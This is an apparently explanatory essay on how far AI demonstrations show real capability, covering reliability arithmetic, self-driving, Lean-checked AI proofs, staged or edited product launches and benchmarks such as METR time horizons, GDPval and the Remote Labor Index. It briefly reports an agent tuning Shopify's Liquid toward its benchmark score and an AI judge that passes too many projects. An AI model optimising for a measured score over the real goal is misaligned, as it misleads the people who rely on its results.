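A single success on a very long task can be better evidence than a success on a short one. An agent that made an uncorrected mistake at one step in 20 would finish a 200-step task about once in 28,000 tries, more than most presenters would make. An agent that does finish must make far fewer mistakes than that or repair most of them. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the company's Claude model worked largely autonomously for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way to the final one. If Claude had needed them all and had got each right 99.9% of the time, with no second chances, its chance of finishing would have been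 less than one in a trillion. But Claude was writing in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, so it could retry any step that Lean rejected.

### When handing over a task pays

A system that often fails can still save time. Let *c* be the minutes someone spends setting up an attempt, *v* the minutes they spend verifying the result, and *H* the minutes the task takes by hand. Assume for now that the check is reliable. Anyone who delegates the task spends *c* + *v* every time, and if the attempt fails, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, they also spend *H* doing it themselves. On average that comes to

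*c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*H*

which is less than *H* whenever *p* is above (*c* + *v*)/*H*.

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and a person does it by hand whenever the system fails. If the attempt and the check together take 15 minutes, delegating saves time on average when the system succeeds more than 25% of the time. If they take 50 minutes, it has to succeed more than 83% of the time. A system that works 90% of the time would save an average of 39 minutes in the first case and four in the second. Retrying until the system succeeds, instead of doing the task by hand, gives the same break-even points if the tries are independent.

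A clip of one success shows only that *p* is above zero, and it can hide *c* and *v*. For Google's operating system, the phrase "single prompt" hid the work of writing that prompt.

Checks also miss some failures. Suppose the system works 90% of the time, the attempt and check take 15 minutes, and the check catches nine failures in ten. One delegated task in 100 then ends in a mistake that nobody notices. If such a mistake takes 40 hours to fix, it adds 24 minutes to the average task. The total, including redoing the caught failures by hand, is about 44 minutes, which is still less than the hour the task takes by hand. If the mistake takes 100 hours to fix, the total is about 80 minutes, and delegating is slower than doing the work by hand. This ignores the mistakes people make when they do the work themselves. Rare, unnoticed mistakes can therefore matter more than the success rate.

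### The march of nines

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, called the progress from demonstration to product a "march of nines". Working 90% of the time is the first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% is the third, and in his experience each takes the same amount of work. Someone who takes 500 trips a year would have 50 failures a year with one nine, five with two and one every two years with three. A demonstration that works 90% of the time can therefore look nearly finished when most of the work remains.

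Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in a car from Google's self-driving project, now Waymo. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close.

He could not have learned much from one perfect drive. Patel put the human rate at about one mistake every 400,000 miles. A car that made one every 400 miles, a thousand times as often, would complete 95% of 20-mile drives without a mistake. To be confident that a car matched the human rate, an observer would need about 1.2 million miles without a mistake.

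Waymo began taking safety drivers out of its cars in 2020. It had about 2,000 cars in commercial service in August 2025 and planned to build about 2,000 more in 2026. Even 4,000 cars would be only about one in 70,000 vehicles on American roads, 40 years after the truck. Other companies dropped out. Cruise had 400 cars in San Francisco in 2023, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

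Waymo passengers cannot see everything that keeps the service running. When a car's software can't determine which lane to take, for example, the car can stop and request help from a remote worker. Karpathy suspected people were more involved than riders realised, though he admitted he didn't know how Waymo's system works.

The claim that every nine takes equal work is a rule of thumb from one engineer, Karpathy. He wasn't sure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three in his five years there. That works out to roughly two years per nine, so the four nines between 90% and 99.999% would take about seven to ten years.

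Patel doubted that other kinds of AI would take as long. He argued that much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, and that today's models already have a good deal of both. He added that copying software is far cheaper than building cars. Karpathy agreed about the cost but was less sure about the head start, because the models still had many gaps. He thought the comparison with self-driving applied wherever failure could do serious harm, including in software that stores millions of people's personal details, but not to casual programming, where a bug does little harm.

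Within a year of that interview, Claude had done its 11 days of work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Self-driving therefore seems a poor guide to how fast AI will advance in work where a computer catches the mistakes, and a better guide where mistakes would harm passengers or customers first.

### When one success is enough

A proof has to be found only once. If a model fails a thousand times and then proves a theorem, the proof is as valid as if the first try had worked, so showing only the successful attempt does no harm.

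A good example is VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s about two calculations on a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. The permanent is the sum of all the products formed by taking one number from each row, all from different columns. The determinant is the same sum, except that half the products get a minus sign. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains in the Computational Complexity post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the minus signs make an enormous difference. A computer can find the determinant using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. Valiant conjectured that this is impossible for the permanent.

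On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof that he was right, and OpenAI released another later that day. Both came with Lean versions. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) considers these a stricter guarantee than mathematicians normally require of a journal article.

A claimed proof that no computer has checked is more like a demonstration until experts have worked through it. In 2019 Aaronson blogged about an attempted proof of a conjecture he had made with Andris Ambainis, but the proof turned out to be wrong, as he recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). The AI proof in the title arrived this November.

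A low success rate is tolerable when results take little time to check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model, or roughly 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the 4,000. An accounting tool that worked 6% of the time would be useless. But suppose a mathematician would need a year, or 2,000 hours, to solve one of these problems. By the break-even formula, handing it to the model saves time on average if the attempt and the check take less than 120 hours of somebody's time. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result takes computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

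A person still has to check that the statement in the Lean code matches the one in the paper, because Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it lets all the numbers be zero. Of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not said that it did. Three papers without Lean code have been withdrawn because of a sign error.

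Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, and he needed a 96-core machine from Anthropic. This is still much easier than verifying Andrew Wiles's original 129-page proof, which took people months.

Understanding a proof takes more than verifying it. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson noted that OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture, a central problem about the limits of approximate computation, had a Lean certificate before any human seemed to understand it.

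One proof is also weak evidence that another will follow. Fortnow and Aaronson both accept that VP ≠ VNP, but they disagree about what it implies for P versus NP, the more famous question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Fortnow thinks the new technique can't handle ordinary computation and that P versus NP remains far out of reach for people and machines. Aaronson thinks nobody knows whether an answer will take a week or a year.

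The value of a demonstration therefore depends on how hard it is to check a result and how much harm a wrong one would do. Both can vary within a single job. A lawyer who needs a precedent can look up the one an AI research tool suggests and read it in a few minutes, so a tool that finds a good one even a third of the time may be well worth using. A lawyer who needs to know that no precedent points the other way can't check that without repeating the search, and could lose the case if the tool has missed one. The same successful demonstration should impress the first lawyer much more than the second.

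## AI launches that misled, in both directions

A presenter who shows every attempt can still mislead people if the system on stage isn't the one they will be able to use. AI demonstrations have differed from the product in at least five ways, and in each case asking a simple question would have revealed the difference.

| Difference | Case | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Google's Gemini video, 2023 | What did the model receive, and how long did it take to answer? |
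| Chosen examples | Tesla's self-driving video, 2016 | How many runs did this take? |
| Hidden human help | Tesla's humanoid robots, 2024 | Is anybody controlling this robot? |
| Narrow conditions | Laundroid, the folding machine, 2018 | Can it fold my shirt? |
| Unstated cost or delay | OpenAI's Sora video app, 2025 | Who is paying for the computing? |

### Google's Gemini video

On 6 December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video of a person drawing, playing games and doing magic tricks while an AI seemed to watch and reply immediately. Google had given the model still frames from the footage and typed the prompts, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, but viewers could reasonably conclude that Gemini was following live speech and video.

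Google described the method the same day in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post by one of its creative directors that shows how much help the model had. When Chen showed it a picture of a fist, Gemini answered that a person was knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors when Chen put three hand pictures together and hinted that it was a game. For the three-cup ball trick, Chen gave Gemini two worked examples before asking about a new swap, and admitted that Gemini sometimes got the answer wrong when two empty cups changed places.

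In the video, Gemini also seems to invent a geography game after a person asks for an idea based on a map. But the typed prompt in Chen's post already contains the game's rules, followed by examples of a right and a wrong guess.

Five days later Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice-president in charge of its assistant, said the video was "completely real" and that Google had only shortened parts of it (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). The model's answers may well have been genuine, but her claim that all the prompts were real is harder to accept, because the request viewers hear about the map differs from the one in Chen's post.

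Google disclosed some of the editing. The video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout", and a note in the description, below the "more" button, mentioned reduced delays, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. Neither gave the real waiting time. In September 2024, after an inquiry by an American advertising watchdog, Google agreed to unlist the video, though people can still watch it beside Chen's post, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024). The watchdog did not rule on whether the video was misleading.

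Google's 2023 demo video showed Gemini doing things it could not yet do, but it was a fair forecast of what Gemini would do about 18 months later. In May 2025, Google made live conversation through a phone's camera free to Gemini users.

### Tesla's car and its robots

Tesla's October 2016 video shows a car driving through side streets, along a highway and into a parking space. It opens with text stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted that the car had made the trip with "no human input at all" (Carpenter 2023, *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?*). Many people took this to mean that Tesla had more or less solved self-driving.

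Six years later Ashok Elluswamy, who ran Tesla's Autopilot software, explained under oath how his team had made the video. They mapped the route in 3D beforehand, drivers took over during test runs, and one car hit a fence while trying to park itself, according to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*.

Much of this was already public. California makes companies report how often a safety driver has to take over from a self-driving car. Harris, in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, counted 182 takeovers in Tesla's 550 miles for 2016, or about one every three miles, nearly all on one long October weekend. Consumer Watchdog reports that Tesla drove 96% of those miles in three rainy days, mainly to film advertising. The route was a few miles long, so most runs probably included at least one takeover.

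Electrek's *Here's the real story behind Tesla's 'staged' self-driving video* (2023) defends Tesla. It points out that the footage is unedited and that the car did drive itself, though with custom software and maps. It adds that by 2023 a customer's car with Tesla's latest software could drive the same route. Elluswamy said the aim was "to portray what was possible to build into the system". Musk's emails from the time, reported by Bloomberg and quoted by Carscoops, partly support him. Musk wrote that it was fine to "hardcode some of it" and that he would tell the world what the car *will* be able to do, but his tweet was in the present tense.

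The California DMV ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had misled buyers by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" in its advertising from 2021 onwards, and Tesla has since stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

At a party near Los Angeles in October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. One analyst who attended wrote that such a robot was "potentially much closer to a reality" than people had thought. According to Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024), employees had remotely controlled many of the robots' interactions with guests, although the robots walked by themselves. Elon Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the party, which left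 too little time to prepare the software.

In Tesla's reply, Optimus engineer Milan Kovac wrote of the robots that "of course they were human assisted to some extent", according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024). Musk hadn't mentioned the assistance on the webcast, but guests could have found out by asking. In at least one video, a robot serving drinks says that a human is assisting it.

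The party still provided some evidence about the robots, even though people were controlling them remotely. Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley called it a demonstration of "degrees of freedom and agility", which seems right. Guests saw that the robot's body could pour a drink when a person supplied the judgement. They learned almost nothing about whether software could supply that judgement, as Musk was promising when he talked about robots that babysit and fetch the groceries.

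Hidden human help also makes later demonstrations harder to interpret. In December 2025, a Tesla Optimus robot in Miami knocked over some water bottles, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that people online guessed its operator had been taking off a headset. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether they were right, and the company did not respond to questions. Two months earlier, Musk had said that the robot's kung fu was controlled by AI alone.

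Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that by October 2026 Musk expected to deliver Optimus robots to outside customers around the end of 2027, and that the hands, durability and AI were still unfinished. Musk also argued that many humanoid robots only run scripted routines in demonstrations, and promised a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance.

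### The wrong T-shirt

Laundroid's failure in Las Vegas is easier to explain than most because a reporter, Dami Lee of The Verge, tested it with her own black T-shirt. Engineers needed about 15 minutes to get the shirt out, and explained that the cameras could recognise only the brightly coloured shirts they had brought for the show, according to Mind Matters (2019), which quotes Lee. Anyone who had seen only the prepared shirts would have concluded that the machine could fold laundry, though slowly, since even in theory it took five to ten minutes per T-shirt and a couple of hours per load.

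Seven Dreamers, maker of the Laundroid folding machine, first planned for it to wash, dry and iron as well (Engadget, 2019). The company raised about $89 million and owed about $20 million when it filed for bankruptcy in April 2019 (Demaitre, 2019, *Consumer robots still struggle as Laundroid maker Seven Dreamers files for bankruptcy*). NCSES records virtually no sales.

A better trial takes place in the buyer's home. The technology journalist Joanna Stern had a start-up bring a newer laundry-folding robot to hers, where it had never been before. It took two minutes to fold a shirt and could not sort socks. Stern was still impressed, and she labelled her clip as heavily sped up.

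### Products that drew a crowd and lost it

Humane, a start-up founded by former Apple employees, sold the AI Pin, a badge with a camera, a voice assistant and a tiny projector that put text on the wearer's palm. It cost $699 plus $24 a month, and many people saw it as a first step beyond the phone. The launch video in November 2023 contained a warning sign, when the assistant recommended Australia and East Timor for watching the April 2024 eclipse, which crossed North America.

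Humane hoped to sell 100,000 Ai Pins in the first year and had taken about 10,000 orders by the spring of 2024. That August, The Verge reported that returns had outnumbered new purchases since May, leaving about 7,000 pins with customers. Humane said the report contained inaccuracies. HP bought most of the company's assets for $116 million in February 2025, and the pins stopped working at the end of that month. Buyers of the pin, like buyers of Google Glass, could have asked what it did better than the phone they already had.

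OpenAI's Sora app, by contrast, attracted users quickly. From the end of September 2025, they could describe a scene and get a short video, often starring themselves or their friends, then scroll through other people's. OpenAI said its new video model might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video", a reference to the model behind the first ChatGPT. The app topped Apple's chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). That October, people could easily have concluded that OpenAI had another product as successful as ChatGPT.

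Monthly downloads of OpenAI's Sora app fell from 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months*. ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success* reports that downloads dropped 32% in December, when app downloads usually rise, and another 45% in January, while users' spending fell from $540,000 in December to $367,000 in January.

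Falling downloads don't prove that existing users left, since each person usually installs an app once. Spending fell by about a third in January, less than downloads did, so some paying users probably stayed. But a Fudan University summary of the episode contrasts the app's more than 8 million downloads in the last quarter of 2025 with its retention, the share of users who keep coming back. In October, the important unknown was how many of the first million users would still be opening the app in December.

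The Sora app earned about $2.1 million, or roughly 20 cents per download, while OpenAI had to run a large model for every clip. On 24 March 2026, less than six months after the launch, OpenAI announced it would close the app. The company said it would move the computing power elsewhere and have the research team work on simulating the physical world and on robotics. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters to Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the deal collapsed before any money changed hands.

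Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) connects the closure to a change of strategy after Google released a strong rival model. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes alarm in Hollywood, which probably didn't help. The closure is therefore good evidence that the app did not become a habit for its users, but rather weak evidence about demand for AI video, which film and advertising studios might want even if few people want a social network made of it.

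### Which launches get investigated

Cases like these reach the public because someone had a reason to investigate. Lawyers questioned Elluswamy because a driver had died in another Tesla, and reporters examined the Gemini video closely because more than a million people had watched it. Hardly anyone writes about a demonstration that matched the product, so these cases, like the list of 19 failed innovations, can't be used to estimate how often demonstrations mislead.

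Launches that make AI look weaker than it is are even less well documented, because companies are rarely sued or investigated for understating what a product can do.

### When a weak product hides a strong system

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, the former head of Tesla's self-driving work, described two OpenAI products that gave opposite impressions of AI. He wrote that the free voice mode "will fumble the dumbest questions" in Instagram clips, while the most expensive version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could work for an hour and restructure an entire code base, or find and exploit security holes.

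The software developer Simon Willison, who quoted the remark, explained that part of the gap came from voice mode running on a much older and weaker model. When a user asked for its knowledge cutoff, it answered April 2024, two years earlier. Willison thought people naturally assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one, but voice mode wasn't. People who concluded from the clips that AI still couldn't handle easy questions were right about that product, but to judge the technology they needed to know which model it used and whether the company sold a better one.

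The clips are also demonstrations, chosen because they were funny. An assistant that answered 99.9% of questions correctly would still make 1,000 mistakes per million answers, more than enough to provide the clips on Instagram.

Karpathy gave two reasons why AI had improved more at coding than at other work. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so a company can train a model on millions of attempts marked by a computer, whereas essays are much harder to mark. Businesses also pay well for coding, so companies assign more staff to it. If he is right, programmers are liable to make the opposite mistake. They see AI at its best all day and may expect the same quality in work that no computer can mark.

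The release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 led many people to underrate AI's progress. ChatGPT now chose automatically whether to answer quickly or think at length, but this switching broke on the first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the fault made the model seem "way dumber". OpenAI had also removed older models that some users were fond of, though it soon restored one of them, GPT-4o, for paying customers. People had waited more than two years for a successor to GPT-4, and plenty of them concluded that progress was running out. In the New Yorker that month, Cal Newport asked whether AI might not get much better than this.

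GPT-5 was a modest step for everyday conversation, but it was a poor basis for a forecast, partly because it wasn't OpenAI's strongest system. This was public knowledge at launch. Three weeks earlier, the company had announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months.

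The launch also got more people using stronger AI. Within days, Altman said the share of free users who used a thinking model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. That was still a small minority, so most people judged GPT-5 by its quick answers.

Coding agents improved sharply soon afterwards. In October 2025 Karpathy said they had been "net unhelpful" on nanochat, a small language-model project of his, because the code was unusual and the agents kept trying to make it look like the common kind they had seen online. He was judging from his own work and not from a launch, and Willison, looking at the same tools that month, thought useful coding agents had already arrived. By February 2026 Karpathy had changed his mind, writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Fifteen months after GPT-5's release, OpenAI published its proof of VP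 ≠ VNP.

People who don't write software had little chance to notice the change in December. One of the clearer examples is Liquid, software that the online-shop company Shopify uses to build web pages. Hundreds of programmers had been tuning it for 20 years. In March 2026 Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, set an agent to work on it for two days. The agent ran about 120 experiments and kept the changes that helped, with 974 automated tests to catch anything it broke. Liquid ended up 53% faster on the benchmark, though real shop pages may gain less because the agent was trying to improve that score. Lütke published all the changes, so other programmers could check them.

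## Controlled tests of what AI can do

A controlled test removes most of the presenter's choices. The testers fix the tasks before they see how a system does on them, run it on each task a set number of times and count every run. Many also have people do the same tasks. A system that works 30% of the time scores about 30%, however good its best run looks. But the testers still choose the tasks, the tools the system gets and what counts as success, and these choices greatly affect the score. In February 2026, the best score was 74% on one test of paid work and 4% on another.

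### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted test comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of completing a job that takes a skilled person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person, so the horizon measures how hard a task it can manage, not how long it can run.

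METR's main set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest more than 20 hours. METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks, timed them, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Each model tries each task about six to eight times, and METR scores every run as a pass or a fail.

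METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve it fits to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. For an 80% chance, (*t*/*h*)^β has to equal ¼, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β). It is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and far shorter if the curve is shallow. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. A firm that needs four successes in five should plan around the 80% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

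"Half the time" could describe either of Narayanan's two agents, the one that always fails on the same tasks or the one that fails at random. METR's data suggest a mixture of the two. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

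### How far to trust a horizon

To place a model on the scale, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by the spring of 2026 too few were left. Understanding AI reported that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

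The curve fitting can also produce odd results. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, as expected. The 50% horizon fell because a few failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallow, and a shallow curve reaches 50% at longer task lengths. Dropping the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut the 50% horizon to about seven hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mostly reflects how much a handful of tasks can move the result.

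The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The lengths of the longest tasks in the set are therefore probably overestimated, and correcting for that might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%. But METR also ignores failed human attempts, and counting them would raise horizons by 28–47%, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong.

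The trend is more reliable than any single point on it. In every variation ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10%. But a doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

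*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November, using a set with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

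The main objection to time horizons is that METR built them from tasks with clear, checkable answers. METR agrees that this matters, and found earlier that agents do substantially worse when a person judges the whole piece of work than when a program tests it. The November update added some tasks that call for judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

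### Office tasks and freelance projects

Two other tests rely on human judges. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks, which include preparing a quote for a buyer of medical equipment and answering an inquiry about a government savings plan. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that a specialist in the field compares two unlabelled pieces of work, one from a model and one from a human expert, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

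CoinGeek reported that when OpenAI launched GDPval in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47% of its comparisons and OpenAI's own GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%. OpenAI was probably not just advertising, since it published a test in which a rival's model came first. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can finish a whole freelance project. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, introduced the test a month after GDPval. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already done for clients on Upwork, such as animating a set of earbuds or arranging "Singing in the Rain" for a particular group of instruments. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. Three reviewers compare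 the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The best agent at launch met that standard on six projects, or 2.5%.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks come from | Professionals devised them for the test | Real projects that clients paid for |
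| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Video, 3D models, design and audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score, autumn 2025 | 47% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

A reader in 2025 could have concluded from the first column alone that AI was about to match office professionals, or from the second alone that it could do almost no paid work. Both tests count a draw with a human as a success, so the passing standard explains little of the gap. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, mention the longer projects in the Remote Labor Index and the general weakness of AI models outside text.

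The second reason looks much stronger than the first. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports results from July 2026, shows that models do about as well on the index's long projects as on its short ones. Transcribing a piece of music is quick for a professional and still beyond the models, whereas some digital art that takes a person hours takes a model minutes. (Time horizons therefore don't work for this kind of work, since they assume that longer means harder.)

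The set-up also held back the first agents, which had an hour per project and little of the right software. When the testers allowed more time and installed more programs, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so most of the shortfall came from the agents' own limits.

GDPval's results may also slightly overstate the models' abilities. Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of the comparisons where the work was plain text, but 45–48% where it was a PDF, spreadsheet or slide deck, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). A neat layout could have swayed some graders, but this is only a hint because the tasks also differed between formats. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about what keeps graders from judging by appearances.

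### Whether the gap has closed

The gap between AI results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index grew from 45 percentage points in autumn 2025 to 70 in February 2026, then narrowed to 58 in July. That month Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, compared with GDPval's 74%. Opus 4.8 had scored 8.3% on the index and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Reviewers had scored 218 of Fable 5's 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, but The Decoder noted that its rate would have been 14.6% even if it had failed all the others.

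GDPval has no equally recent comparison with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks newer models on OpenAI's tasks by comparing them with each other. In November Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, and models from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot were within ten points of it, well inside the margin of error of about 26. The ranking includes no human work, so it can't show whether these models are further ahead of the experts than GPT-5.2 Pro was, or by how much.

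Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in under a year came from better conditions. Agents now get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticises their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 a project, three times the usual amount. A pass mark can also make steady progress look sudden. While almost every project was still failing, Scale Labs also had reviewers compare the AIs' attempts with one another, and newer models kept coming out ahead. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found similarly steady progress in written work. Over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 job tasks showed broad, continuous gains, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas.

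Cheaper tests can overstate what AI can do. To save money on reviewers, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept the work. It tuned the judge until its verdicts matched human ones on earlier models. On newer models, though, the judge passed far too many projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people had passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, when people had passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

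GPT-5.5 was asked to redesign a bathroom and provide a floor plan and realistic pictures of the finished room. It delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen. An AI judge might miss this, because it would have to open the 3D file in the right program, and current agents are bad at using such programs.

The index leaves out any project that involves talking to the client, and it leans heavily towards visual work because reviewers have to be able to look at the result. It also gives no credit for work that a professional could finish in an hour. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful in practice as it improves on both tests, mostly for isolated tasks that people delegate to it.

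### Ceiling and floor

Most benchmarks get harder as models improve, so they measure the most a model can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google researchers, instead contains 544 questions that are easy for people. Its title plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. One of the Google questions shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that differ only in details, such as names or the order of clauses.

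Each model answered each question six times. Kelly and colleagues then calculated a ceiling, the chance that at least one of four answers is right, and a floor, the chance that all four are. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, any four of its answers include a right one, so its ceiling is 100%. Only five of the 15 ways to pick four answers leave out the wrong one, so its floor is 33%. Its ordinary score would be 83%. The floor for a whole family is much stricter, because the model has to get all 16 answers right.

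The five best of 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. Their ceiling for a family was 100%, while their floor averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Smaller, faster models were far less consistent. The least reliable of 12 that Kelly and colleagues singled out had a floor of 18.6%, but its ceiling was above 98%, so a demonstration would have made it look as good as the best models.

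If the best models made mistakes at random, a 97% success rate would give them a floor of only about 61%, by the same arithmetic as for long tasks. Their actual floor is much higher, so their mistakes must cluster on certain questions. Most of these are visual, since visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped far less on visual questions than on text.

The test's design makes the floor look worse than it would in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed it, so the set can't show how often a model slips on a typical easy question. The models also compare better with people than the name suggests. Volunteers with pen and paper got 90.8% of the final set's original questions right, usually in about a minute, even though the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of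 four people solved. The best models scored higher than that on one try. Each person answered a question only once, so nobody knows the human floor. If people slipped at random 9% of the time, they would get a question right 16 times out of 16 only about a fifth of the time.

### The cost of reaching a score

A benchmark score also has a price, which leaderboards often leave out. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That 750-fold fall is much steeper than the average rate, which would give about a 47-fold fall over 18 months.

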